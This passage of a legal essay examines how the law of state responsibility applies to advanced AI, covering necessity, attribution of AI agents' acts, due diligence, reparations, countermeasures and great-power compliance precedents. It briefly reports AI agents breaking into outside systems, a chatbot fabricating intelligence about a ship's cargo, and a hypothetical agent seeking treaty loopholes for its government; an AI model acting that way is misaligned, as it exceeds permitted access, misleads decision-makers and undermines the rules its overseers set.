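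Suppose a government secretly destroys a rival's AI training runs because it fears the rival will otherwise gain a decisive advantage. Its independence is surely an essential interest, and the loss would be grave. The other conditions for necessity would be much harder to meet. Forecasts of AI progress are too uncertain to show that a rival's dominance is inevitable. The government could negotiate, strengthen its own defences or spend more on research, and the ILC's commentary rules out necessity where other lawful means exist, even if they cost more. Sabotage might also seriously damage the rival's own security. And if the government had been racing too, it would have helped to create the danger. An armed attack would be harder still to excuse, because Article 26 allows no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression.

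The plea of necessity would be more persuasive if a foreign company were about to release a system that its own engineers expected to lose control of, the company's government refused to act, and a brief intrusion would stop the release. The intruding state would then be trying to prevent a disaster that threatened everyone, including the company's country, and a court might accept the plea. A state that only wanted to be first to build superhuman AI could not make this argument, and a state that had already built it before its rivals would struggle to claim that they endangered it.

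A state also cannot excuse itself by citing its own law. Under Article 3, only international law determines whether an act is wrongful. Under Article 32, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to stop the wrong or repair the damage. If a national security statute had authorised the foreign ministry to enter the portal, the ministry's lawyers could rely on that statute in their own courts, but not as a defence against Australia.

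### Whether AI opens a gap in responsibility

Writers on military AI often warn of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is legally answerable. Most of that debate is about individuals, because it may be hard to convict a commander who neither intended nor foresaw what a weapon did. The worry extends to states because the ILC's commentary on Article 2 treats human conduct as a necessary part of anything a state does. If an AI agent does something that no official chose, it's not obvious that the state has acted.

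In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin accepts that a system's operator may have little influence over it. Software can suggest targets faster than anyone can assess them, and operators then tend to approve whatever it recommends. But somebody decided to use the system and set its limits. If an air defence system fires automatically at the wrong target, Boutin would attribute the strike to the state through the commanders or political leaders who deployed it. She concludes that AI creates no responsibility gap for states, although the relevant human conduct may be that of decision-makers rather than operators.

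Boutin argues that a state can also commit a wrong before anyone uses the system. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. She argues that this check covers many military AI systems besides weapons, and that a state must stop or redesign any system it finds cannot comply. The same applies when the state buys from a private supplier, and it must ask how the system works even if the supplier claims trade secrets. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, so this duty binds it only to the extent that it is also customary international law.

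Pacholska reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Boutin thinks attribution requires human conduct that helped to cause the breach. Pacholska says the law of state responsibility does not depend on causation, and that attribution follows from the legal relationship between the state and whoever acted. She tests this with a hypothetical case in which villagers fleeing an armed group approach a military base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and an automated defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile and the commander orders the attack. In the other, the system fires without human approval.

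The state may escape responsibility when humans make the decision to attack. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on civilians, but Pacholska thinks an honest and reasonable mistake probably doesn't break that rule, citing a 2005 award between Eritrea and Ethiopia and a 2017 British judgment that both read it as covering intentional attacks. This uncertainty about honest mistakes existed long before AI. If the system fires on its own, however, the commander has breached the law by using it without making sure that anybody checks the targets, and the state is responsible for the commander's conduct.

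For systems that a state runs itself, Boutin and Pacholska seem right about attribution, because a government can't deploy an AI agent without officials deciding to do so. It is harder to establish whether those officials broke a rule. If they tested the agent thoroughly and limited its access, but it still caused harm, they may not have broken a rule against deliberate or careless harm. As AI systems make more of the decisions, lawyers may find it much harder to show that anyone acted wrongly than to show whose agent caused the harm.

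*Treaty-Following AI* is less confident that current law covers attribution. It argues that the acts of a state's AI agents don't yet automatically count as acts of the state, and that states should close this gap. It proposes agents that would carry out a government's instructions except where those would breach a chosen treaty. A capable agent might look for loopholes on its government's behalf, such as the claim that the treaty binds states and the agent is neither a state nor acting for one. The paper discusses giving AI agents legal personality but favors withholding it and attributing their conduct to the state that deploys them.

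The existing Articles on State Responsibility offer several ways to attribute an AI agent's conduct to a state. An agent that could not run without a state's computers might be so dependent on the state that it counts as a state organ. The state might also have effective control over the agent, since it gives the agent instructions and can shut it down. Or governments could agree by treaty to accept their agents' conduct as their own, though it is unclear whether Article 11 allows a state to adopt conduct in advance. The older cases involve only human agents, whom states control mainly through the threat of later punishment. The paper argues that the power to switch off a program is a different kind of control but should still count.

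That last argument is plausible when officials have time to use the switch, but weaker if the agent finishes its work in seconds. An agent's dependence on a state's computers also can't be enough by itself to make the state responsible, or a government that rented out a data centre might become responsible for every customer's agents. An express treaty clause on attribution would avoid most of these difficulties. Pacholska goes further and proposes changing the law to treat fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state that uses them, partly because she thinks it unfair to blame a commander for a properly tested weapon that malfunctions. Boutin is wary of any approach that treats AI systems as independent agents.

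### When AI helps decide to use force

Mistakes matter even more when AI affects a decision to use force against another state. In September 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a ship in the Middle East because it believed China was using the ship to move nuclear weapon parts. Officials then discovered that a chatbot had made up the intelligence, according to the Lowy Institute.

If the navy had boarded the ship, the boarding would have been easy to attribute to the state, because the navy is a state organ. The dispute would have been about whether the mistake excused it. The ILC Articles contain no general excuse for honest error, so a mistake helps a state only when the rule it is accused of breaking allows for one. On the high seas, a warship may normally board a foreign merchant ship only on limited grounds or with the consent of the country where the ship is registered. A false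 report about the ship's cargo would probably not have justified boarding it.

The law on self-defence is less clear. The ICJ held in *Oil Platforms* (2003) that the test of whether defensive force was necessary is strict and objective, which suggests that a sincere belief is not enough. Some lawyers still think that a state should be able to act on an honest and reasonable mistake about an attack, because it may have only minutes to respond. The result would then depend on how much care the state had taken. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2019), by Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray, examines this problem and recommends that states take precautions before they use AI in decisions about war.

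No treaty specifies those precautions. At a minimum, a careful government would test a system on the kind of question it will face, trace important claims to their sources and leave a person enough time to challenge the result. The incident with the ship makes it harder to argue that such checks are unrealistic, because officials did check and the error came to light. A government with superhuman AI might reply that no human could usefully second-guess its system. That argument would be quite strong if the system had an excellent record on similar decisions, but decisions to start a war are rare, so it probably wouldn't have much of a record.

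### The duty to control private AI

Even if the United States didn't break into the Medicare portal, it might have failed to prevent others from doing so. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction from harming other states. The state is responsible for its own failure to act, so nobody needs to attribute the private conduct to it.

States have long been held responsible for failing to prevent wrongs committed by others. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, and in 1872 an arbitration tribunal found that Britain had failed to use due diligence to stop them. The tribunal also rejected Britain's argument that British law had given the government too little power to intervene. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used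 for acts that violate the rights of other states. In the Bosnian genocide case, the court held that the genocide at Srebrenica was not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent it.

*Treaty-Following AI* cites the legal scholar Talita Dias, who found that most states that have taken a position think the duty of due diligence applies online too. Some lawyers still doubt that it covers purely digital harm. The ILC's separate rules on preventing cross-border harm deal with activities that have physical consequences.

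Australia would still have a weak case over the June intrusion. It would have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the risk, and had reasonable means of reducing it. Much of the evidence that OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems became public only later. The harm was also fairly small. A similar intrusion today would be more serious for the United States, because it could no longer claim that the risk was unforeseen.

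The ICJ gave its fullest recent account of due diligence on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change requested by the General Assembly. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment does, but it carries great weight as a statement of the law. The court held unanimously that customary law requires states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This duty exists alongside the climate treaties, so leaving a treaty doesn't end it.

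The court described the standard as stringent because the threat is so serious. What each state must do depends on its capabilities, the available science, international standards and the risks involved. Scientific uncertainty alone does not justify delaying preventive measures. Most importantly for AI, a state can commit a wrong by failing to regulate private companies. For example, a state is responsible if it did not take the regulatory steps that due diligence required to limit a factory's emissions, even though the emissions are not treated as the state's own.

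These principles support the claim that states already have a duty to regulate catastrophic risks from AI. A few governments have jurisdiction over the companies that build the most advanced systems. Executives at those companies have warned publicly of disasters, and an engineered pandemic or an attack on power grids would cause severe physical harm in other countries. Governments can also take practical measures, such as requiring tests before release and reports of serious incidents. On this argument, a government that knew all this and did nothing would be in breach of that duty even without a treaty on AI.

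One good objection is that the climate opinion was about environmental harm, and a court might not extend its reasoning to every dangerous technology. Another is that the evidence on catastrophic AI risk has no standing comparable to the reports the judges had from the UN's climate panel. Governments review those reports and approve their main summaries line by line. Experts also disagree much more about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Precaution answers part of this objection, but a government can't use it to determine which risks are real enough to require action.

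The duty is also one of conduct, so a state that takes reasonable steps has met it even if disaster follows. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether those steps include licensing, limits on computing power or a pause in development. The claim therefore seems sound in a modest form. Existing law probably forbids a state that hosts leading AI companies from ignoring serious, well-documented dangers to other countries, but it doesn't require any particular policy.

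The standard of care rises with a state's capabilities, so the state with the best AI would owe the most. It would have the experts and computing power to test dangerous systems, so it could not plausibly claim that it lacked the means to look for problems.

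## What a wrongdoing state owes and who can enforce it

Suppose a small country owns one of the world's richest copper mines, and a state with a decisive advantage wants the copper for its data centres. The state's drones and robots occupy the mining district without killing anyone. They belong to its army, so the occupation is the state's own act, and the ILC Articles allow no excuse for aggression. The Articles also set out what the state owes the small country, and what that country and others may do if the state refuses to comply.

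### Stopping the wrong and repairing the damage

Article 30 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001) requires the state to end a wrongful act that is still going on and, where the circumstances call for it, to give assurances that it won't repeat the act. Here the state would have to withdraw, and might also have to promise to keep its machines away from the border. Article 31 also requires it to make full reparation for the injury, whether material or moral.

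The standard for full reparation comes from a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, which Poland had taken over from German companies after the First World War. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that reparation must as far as possible undo every consequence of the wrong and put the victim in the position it would probably have been in otherwise.

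Reparation takes three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, so the occupier would hand back the mine. Compensation covers the financial damage that remains, such as the copper already shipped out and any lost profits the country can prove. Satisfaction, for example a formal apology, covers injury that the other two cannot repair, though it must not humiliate the wrongdoer. The wrongdoing state may also owe interest, and it owes less reparation if the victim's carelessness contributed to the damage.

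Under the Articles, a rich occupier can't choose to keep the mine and pay for it. It must return the mine unless that is impossible or would burden it out of all proportion to the benefit, and paying damages doesn't release it from the rule it broke. But compensation is based on the victim's loss, so even if the copper goes into computers that earn a thousand times its price, the country can claim only what it lost. A state that had automated most of its economy could easily pay that.

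### What every other state must do

The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, and Article 40 attaches extra consequences to a serious breach of such a norm. A breach is serious if it is a gross or systematic failure to respect the norm. The United Nations' *Serious breaches of obligations under peremptory norms of general international law* refers to the breach's scale or character. Permanently occupying a country's richest district would very probably qualify as serious.

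Article 41 requires all other states to cooperate by lawful means to end the breach, to refuse to recognise the resulting situation as lawful, and to give no help in maintaining it. In its commentary in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, the ILC concedes that the duty to cooperate may go beyond existing law. Non-recognition has a much longer history, and the commentary gives several examples.

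Non-recognition doesn't seem to have ended the occupations of Manchuria, Kuwait or Namibia by itself, though it may have helped in Namibia. The United States and most members of the League of Nations refused to accept Japan's 1931 seizure of Manchuria as legal, but Japan kept the territory until its defeat in 1945. No state recognised the "comprehensive and eternal merger" with Kuwait that Iraq declared in 1990, and a military coalition drove Iraq out within seven months. The ICJ told states in 1971 not to recognise South Africa's continued rule over Namibia, which became independent in 1990 after years of war, sanctions and negotiation.

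Other states' duty to refuse recognition makes a forced settlement less useful to the occupier. Suppose the dominant state pressed the small country into signing the mine away. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. The commentary on Article 41 adds that inducing the victim to waive its claims doesn't end the wider community's interest in a just settlement, so other states would still have to refuse recognition.

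The duty not to recognise an unlawful situation has limits. The ICJ said that states should still accept ordinary records such as Namibian births and marriages, because ignoring them would only hurt the inhabitants. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal hearing Ukraine's case against Russia over the waters around Crimea accepted that Article 41 binds all states, but found that the General Assembly's resolutions did not prevent it from recognising that Crimea's status was in dispute. It declined to decide any claim that depended on who was sovereign there, so Russia's annexation, which most states reject, narrowed Ukraine's case.

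### Who may bring a claim

Under Article 42, a state may claim as an injured state if the wrongdoer broke an obligation owed to it individually. The owner of the mine clearly qualifies. A state also counts as injured if the obligation was owed to a group of states or to all states and the breach specially affects it.

A third route covers obligations whose breach radically changes the position of every other party. The ILC's usual example is a disarmament treaty, where each state disarms only because the others do. A treaty capping the size of AI training runs would probably work the same way. If one party secretly exceeded the cap, every other party could bring a claim as an injured state, even without losing any money.

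Under Article 48, even a state that wasn't injured may demand that a wrongdoer stop breaching an obligation to the international community as a whole, such as the ban on genocide, and make reparation to the victims. It can't claim compensation for itself. The Gambia used this principle in 2019 when it sued Myanmar at the ICJ over the treatment of the Rohingya, though no Gambian had suffered. It could sue only because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, which gives the court jurisdiction over such disputes.

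### How countermeasures work

In the 1970s the US airline Pan Am wanted to fly passengers from the American west coast to Paris, moving them to a smaller plane in London. France refused to allow the change. The United States responded by ordering Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles, a route that an air services treaty would normally have protected. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal found that France had broken the treaty first and that the American response was lawful.

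The American order was a countermeasure, which is a non-forcible act that would be unlawful if it didn't answer an earlier wrong. Lawyers distinguish it from retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid. States may use retorsion whenever they like. ILSA's *Countermeasures*, which reprints the ILC's commentary, explains the conditions in Articles 49 to 53:

- A countermeasure must aim to make the wrongdoer stop or pay reparation, and it may not punish.
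- The injured state must first demand compliance, then give notice and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it has to act urgently to protect its rights.
- It may suspend only its obligations to the wrongdoer, and should choose steps that it can later reverse as far as possible.
- It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with embassies and diplomats.
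- It must suspend the measure if the wrong has ceased and a court with binding power is hearing the dispute, unless the wrongdoer obstructs the case. It must end the measure once the wrongdoer has stopped and made reparation.

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it was mistaken about the original wrong, its countermeasure is itself a wrong, and the other state can claim against it.

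A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The United Nations' *Proportionality* shows that this assessment includes matters of principle as well as sums of money. In the Pan Am case, the American order was rather harsher on the French airlines than France's refusal had been on Pan Am, but the tribunal also weighed the principle at stake for American air transport policy. The ICJ was stricter in the Danube dams case. Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning its share of the work, but the court found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of the water.

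The response need not be of the same kind as the wrong. A July 2001 draft of the International Law Commission's commentary (2001) explained that a like-for-like rule would reward a state for outrages its victim was unwilling to commit. Such a rule would also fail when the victim had no equivalent obligation to suspend. The small country can't occupy a mine in return, but it could stop honouring a patent or trade agreement.

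Mexico's experience shows that these conditions are hard to meet, and that a weaker state can lose even if its original complaint is sound. Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, and argued that the tax was meant to make the United States honour the North American Free Trade Agreement. American companies that made corn syrup sued. One tribunal found in 2007 that Mexico had not adopted the tax to induce compliance, and that it could have used other measures that left investors' protection intact. Another held in 2008 that the companies had rights of their own, which Mexico could not suspend in response to their government's conduct. That tribunal also had no power to decide whether the United States had broken the agreement, because the United States was not a party to the case.

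The ILC knew that countermeasures favour the strong, and its commentary warns that "factual inequalities between States" make abuse more likely. According to a United Nations summary record, ILC member James Kateka said in 2000 that strong powers might abuse countermeasures against the weak, while the weak might have nothing to use except diplomatic protest notes. *Third-party countermeasures* cites the Don Pacifico affair of 1850, when the British navy blockaded the Greek port of Piraeus over a private claim against Greece. Article 50 would forbid such a blockade today, but economic pressure can be nearly as one-sided. If a poor country broke a minor treaty, a dominant state could suspend an agreement that gave the country's hospitals access to advanced AI. The rule of proportionality would limit this response if somebody could apply it.

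### Whether other states may join in

Countermeasures would be a more serious threat if all the injured state's allies could take them too. In Article 54, the ILC preserved the right of other states to take "lawful measures" against a wrongdoer, but it did not decide whether these include countermeasures.

By 2001 there were several precedents, nearly all involving Western governments. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda, whose government it accused of genocide. In 1981, after Poland imposed martial law, Western states stopped flights by the Polish or Soviet airlines without giving the notice their air treaties required. In 1982 European states suspended trade with Argentina at Britain's request after it invaded the Falkland Islands. In 1998 Britain planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice required by their aviation treaty, but instead banned its flights immediately because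 of the crisis in Kosovo. It said that Milošević's government had lost the right to insist on the notice because of his record on human rights.

Other cases give less support to a general right to take countermeasures. In 1982, when the Netherlands suspended aid it owed Suriname under a treaty, it argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed and did not claim such a right. The ILC concluded that practice was sparse and that no clearly recognised right existed.

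Governments still disagree about whether other states may help an injured state with countermeasures, including against cyber operations. In 2019 Estonia said they may do so in response to a malicious cyber operation, while France said international law doesn't allow it. The sanctions on Russia have added far more state practice, and a right to join in now seems easier to defend than it was in 2001, but the question isn't settled.

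### Russia's frozen reserves

The European Union (EU) froze the Russian central bank's large reserves in Europe within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to condemn the invasion as aggression. About €210 billion is still frozen, and Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, held €204 billion of it in September 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026).

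The freeze fits most of the conditions for a countermeasure quite well. The EU can release the money, so the measure is reversible. Under the ILC's commentary, a temporary freeze may be urgent enough to go ahead without notice, which makes sense because a warned government would move its funds. The sum is also modest next to the injury, since rebuilding Ukraine would cost almost three times what Euroclear holds. But Russia invaded Ukraine, not Belgium, so if the freeze breaches obligations to Russia, such as the immunity of central bank property, it is lawful as a countermeasure only if uninjured states may take one. Some lawyers argue that an administrative freeze doesn't breach immunity, because immunity protects property only from courts.

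Keeping the money frozen until Russia pays reparations is also consistent with Article 49, because countermeasures may aim at reparation as well as at ending the wrong. Giving the money to Ukraine is much harder to justify. It would be hard to return once Ukraine had spent it, and according to the commentary, countermeasures should not create situations that can't later be put right. Supporters of confiscation reply that Article 49 requires reversibility only as far as possible, and that Russia owes Ukraine more than this amount, so the transfer would merely settle part of its debt. That reply has some force, but no court or commission has yet fixed a sum that Russia accepts, and the Articles give states no general right to collect a debt by seizing the debtor's property.

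In 2025 the European Commission proposed to get around this difficulty with a loan to Ukraine funded from the frozen cash. Russia would keep its legal claim to the money, and Ukraine would repay the loan only after receiving reparations. Modern Ghana's *EU Moves to Indefinitely Freeze Russian Assets, Clearing Path for Ukraine Loan* put the planned loan at up to €165 billion and called it effectively a grant, an advance on future reparations. On 12 December the EU made the freeze indefinite, as *EU has agreed to freeze €210 billion of Russian assets indefinitely* reports, so Hungary and Slovakia could no longer end it by refusing one of its six-monthly renewals. A week later EU leaders chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead of using the frozen assets.

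Law played some part in that choice, though it's hard to say how much. Belgium objected because of the legal risk and the danger to financial stability, and it also feared retaliation. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Seven things to know about the EU's €90bn loan to Ukraine* (2025) reports that Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, said Moscow had threatened consequences for his country and for him personally. Euroclear argues that investors may avoid Europe if they doubt its respect for property and law. As with the IMF's rules on payments, a legal norm seems to have influenced governments partly through the reaction of markets.

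The EU has been less cautious about the income from the frozen money, and treats that income as Euroclear's rather than Russia's. Fakti's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations* reports about €8 billion in extraordinary revenues, of which €3.8 billion has reached Ukraine.

Russia has retaliated in its own courts. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about $250 billion, and two appeals failed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026). Euroclear rejects the court's jurisdiction and has sued in Belgium to block enforcement. Russia could still try to seize Euroclear's property in countries it considers friendly. Kyiv Independent reports that Russian retaliation had cost the company €233 million by October, about two-thirds of it in legal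 fees.

On 18 November 2026 the Commission proposed to lend Ukraine another €45 billion for 2027, and reserved the right to use the frozen assets if Russia never pays. UNN's *24 EU countries supported a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine* (2026) reports that 24 of the EU's 27 members backed the loan. But a summit ended on 27 November without a deal, mainly because of disputes over who would guarantee the borrowing, according to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026). The leaders planned to return to the question in mid-December. The reserves remain frozen, and the EU has not confiscated them.

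The freeze of Russia's reserves is probably the largest test of collective economic pressure on a major power. Other states have deprived Russia of a huge sum for years despite its veto and nuclear weapons, but they have not made it withdraw or pay. They could freeze the reserves only because Russia had left them in Europe. A state planning to use a decisive advantage could bring its money home first, and Russia's experience gives it a strong reason to do so.

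### The small country's options

The state that owns the copper mine would begin with a protest. Article 43 requires it to notify the occupier of its claim, and it may specify what the occupier must do and what reparation it wants. This requires little more than a functioning government, although the occupier could threaten to take more land if the state complained. The state could also ask the General Assembly for support. No state has a veto there, but the Assembly can only recommend action against the occupier, and governments that depended on the occupier's medicines or software might abstain.

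The occupied country could go to the ICJ if the occupier had consented to the court's jurisdiction, perhaps through an old treaty whose disputes clause covered the occupation. The court could order a withdrawal while it heard the case. The order would be binding, but other states would have to enforce it if the occupier refused. National courts would be less help, because states are generally immune from suit in each other's courts. The ICJ held in 2012 that this immunity applies even to claims about grave breaches of the laws of war.

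The occupier could veto Security Council sanctions if it were a permanent member. Otherwise, the Council could authorise other states to expel the robots, but they would still need an army able to do it. The ban on forcible countermeasures doesn't take away a state's right to resist an armed attack, and allies may help if it asks them, but together they would still be too weak.

The country could still take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, freezing the occupier's bank accounts or closing its airspace to the occupier's airlines. These would work only if the occupier needed something the country could withhold, and the occupier has already taken the copper. Larger states could at least use retorsion, such as refusing to sell the occupier machines for making chips, which doesn't depend on the unsettled question of whether other states may join in countermeasures. This might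 hurt the occupier, but if it could force a withdrawal, the occupier's advantage would not be decisive.

A state with superhuman AI that occupies another country has the same duty to withdraw and pay compensation as any other occupier. But any enforcement beyond a protest depends on the strength of the injured country or of the states willing to help it.

### How the rules help many states act together

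Defenders of international law can fairly reply that this overstates the importance of force. Dozens of governments may dislike the occupation but be afraid to object alone. If they first had to negotiate what counted as a wrong, who could complain and what to demand, the occupier could divide them with threats and favours. The law of state responsibility settles much of this in advance. Any government can see that the occupation is unlawful, that it may object even if it has lost nothing, and that it should demand withdrawal and reparation. It also has reason to expect other governments to reach the same view.

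Non-recognition is the clearest example, because it needs no joint command. Each government can tell its courts and land registries to reject the occupier's title to the mine. Foreign companies might then hesitate to buy the copper, since the original owner could sue them for it. This would matter to an occupier that wanted to sell copper or be accepted as the lawful owner, but much less to one that used all the copper at home. Coordination could also achieve more before the advantage became decisive, while a coalition could still resist.

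A shared judgment that a state acted wrongly can outlast that state's power. In 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The United States refused to recognise the annexation and allowed Baltic diplomats to keep working in Washington for half a century. This did not remove Soviet troops, but when the three countries regained independence in 1991, many governments treated them as the same states that had existed before 1940, with their rights intact. Their independence depended on Soviet power collapsing, and a state with a lasting decisive advantage might never weaken in that way.

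## How powerful states have answered claims against them

No state has yet held a decisive advantage, so the closest evidence is how great powers have treated claims by states that could not force them to pay. Several did pay, though often late and without admitting wrongdoing. Others denied that the court had jurisdiction and carried on as before.

These cases are only indirect evidence of whether law constrained the states involved. A government may pay a claim because it already wanted to repair a friendship, and one that denounces a ruling may later do much of what the ruling required.

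### Britain and the Alabama

In the summer of 1862, the American minister in London warned the British government that the Confederacy had ordered a warship from a yard near Liverpool. Officials took too long to act, and the ship, the *Alabama*, escaped to sea. It captured or burned more than 60 merchant ships before a Union warship sank it in 1864.

Britain had the world's strongest navy, and at first it refused to let anyone else judge its conduct. Some Americans wanted far more than the value of the ships. Senator Charles Sumner argued that British help had doubled the length of the war, which put the claim above $2 billion. In 1871 the two governments agreed to arbitrate. Britain expressed regret and agreed that the five arbitrators would apply a set of rules on the duties of neutral states, although it denied that these had been the law in 1862. The tribunal rejected the claim for the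 longer war and in September 1872 awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. The British arbitrator dissented, but Britain paid in full about a year later.

Britain also benefited from paying. It expected to fight future wars in which the United States would be neutral, and a strict rule against arming raiders would then protect British trade. It also wanted to end a quarrel that might endanger Canada. The law probably mattered most because it gave both sides a procedure and a sum they could accept. In 1877, a commission under the same treaty awarded Britain $5.5 million for American access to Canadian fishing grounds. Many in Washington thought the sum absurd, but the United States paid it.

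### France and the Rainbow Warrior

On 10 July 1985 French intelligence agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing the photographer Fernando Pereira. Greenpeace had planned to use the ship in protests against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied involvement until September. By then New Zealand had caught two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, who later pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences.

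New Zealand couldn't take France to the ICJ without French consent, and it depended on selling butter and lamb to the European Community, where France had strong influence. The two governments asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, for a ruling and promised to accept it. In July 1986 he told France to apologise, pay US$7 million and stop obstructing New Zealand's trade with the Community. New Zealand had to hand over the two agents, who were to spend three years on an isolated French military base.

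France paid, but it didn't keep the agents there for three years. It flew Mafart home for medical treatment in December 1987 and Prieur the following May, when she was pregnant and her father was dying. Neither went back. New Zealand took the matter to a tribunal, whose award appears in the United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990). The arbitrators rejected France's plea of force majeure. They excused Mafart's departure as a medical emergency, but found that France should have sent him back and should not have removed Prieur as it did. The three years had run out by then, so they did not order either agent to return. They recommended that France put $2 million into a friendship fund, which it did.

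In a separate arbitration, Greenpeace won about $8 million from France. But none of these rulings affected the nuclear testing that the bombing was supposed to protect, which France continued in the Pacific until 1996.

### Settling without admitting fault

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. All 290 people on board died. The US government soon offered money to the families as a humanitarian gesture, but insisted that it had acted in self-defence.

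Iran sued at the ICJ in May 1989, relying on aviation treaties both countries had joined. The United States objected to the court's jurisdiction, and in February 1996 the two governments settled before the court ruled on that objection. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The rest settled other disputes, mainly about banks. The United States still did not accept that it had broken the law. Since it had offered compensation before Iran sued, the lawsuit may have affected the amount and timing more than the decision to pay.

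Russia responded in a similar way, though it was much more hostile at first. In September 2013 it seized Greenpeace's ship *Arctic Sunrise* and arrested the 30 people aboard, some of whom had tried to climb an oil platform. The ship flew the Dutch flag, so the Netherlands brought a case under the Law of the Sea Convention. Russia denied jurisdiction and did not take part. That November an international tribunal ordered it to release the ship and the people in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia rejected the order, but within weeks its parliament passed an amnesty that let the activists go home, and Russia released the ship in 2014.

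Three years later, a second tribunal ordered Russia to pay €5.4 million. According to Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, a study of how compliance changes over time, the two countries announced a settlement in May 2019. Russia paid €2.7 million, half the award. It did not comply with either ruling on the tribunals' terms, but the Netherlands got the people, the ship and some of the money.

### The Chagos Islands

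Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then removed the islands' whole population to make way for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Britain's acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries, so Mauritius had to look for other ways to get a ruling.

Mauritius first challenged a marine reserve that Britain had created around the Chagos Islands. In 2015 a law of the sea tribunal found that Britain should have consulted Mauritius properly. Mauritius then persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which did not require British consent. In February 2019 the court said, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Three months later the General Assembly voted 116 to 6 to demand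 that Britain withdraw within six months. Britain replied that the opinion wasn't binding and continued to administer the islands.

Britain and Mauritius began negotiating in 2022. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty that recognises Mauritian sovereignty over the Chagos Islands but keeps Diego Garcia under British control for at least 99 years, at an average cost of £101 million a year. British ministers argued that without a deal, further rulings might interfere with the running of the base. At the start of 2026 the treaty was not in force, and Parliament had not finished the legislation needed to ratify it. President Trump, whose government had earlier welcomed the treaty, called it an act of "great stupidity" in January 2026.

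The opinion seems to have changed British policy, even though nobody could enforce it. But under the bargain, Britain would give up legal title and keep what it and the United States most wanted, which resembles the plan to take the Moon's ice without claiming the ground.

### The United States after Nicaragua and Avena

Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for mining its harbours and supporting the contras. The United States had accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction since 1946, but argued that this case fell outside it. When the judges disagreed, the United States withdrew from the case and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, though it did not hold the United States responsible for all the contras' abuses. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparation,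 with the amount to be decided later.

Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million in aid for the contras, and the aid went ahead anyway. In July and October the United States vetoed Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply. Nicaraguan voters replaced the left-wing Sandinista government in 1990. The new government, which needed American aid, dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid compensation.

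Complying with the ICJ's 2004 judgment in *Avena* would have required very little of the United States. American police had failed to tell 51 Mexicans, all later sentenced to death, that they could contact their consulate. The ICJ required American courts to review each conviction and sentence to see whether the failure had mattered, but it did not order the prisoners' release.

President George W. Bush decided to comply, and his 2005 memorandum, quoted by Webb, told state courts to give effect to the judgment. About a week later, his government withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international duty to obey the ICJ's judgment. But it held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without a statute, and that the president could not impose it on Texas by himself. Congress passed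 no statute, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. The ICJ found in 2009 that the execution had breached American obligations. Texas later executed several more of the 51, although Oklahoma's governor had spared another, Osbaldo Torres, partly because of the original judgment.

### China and Russia

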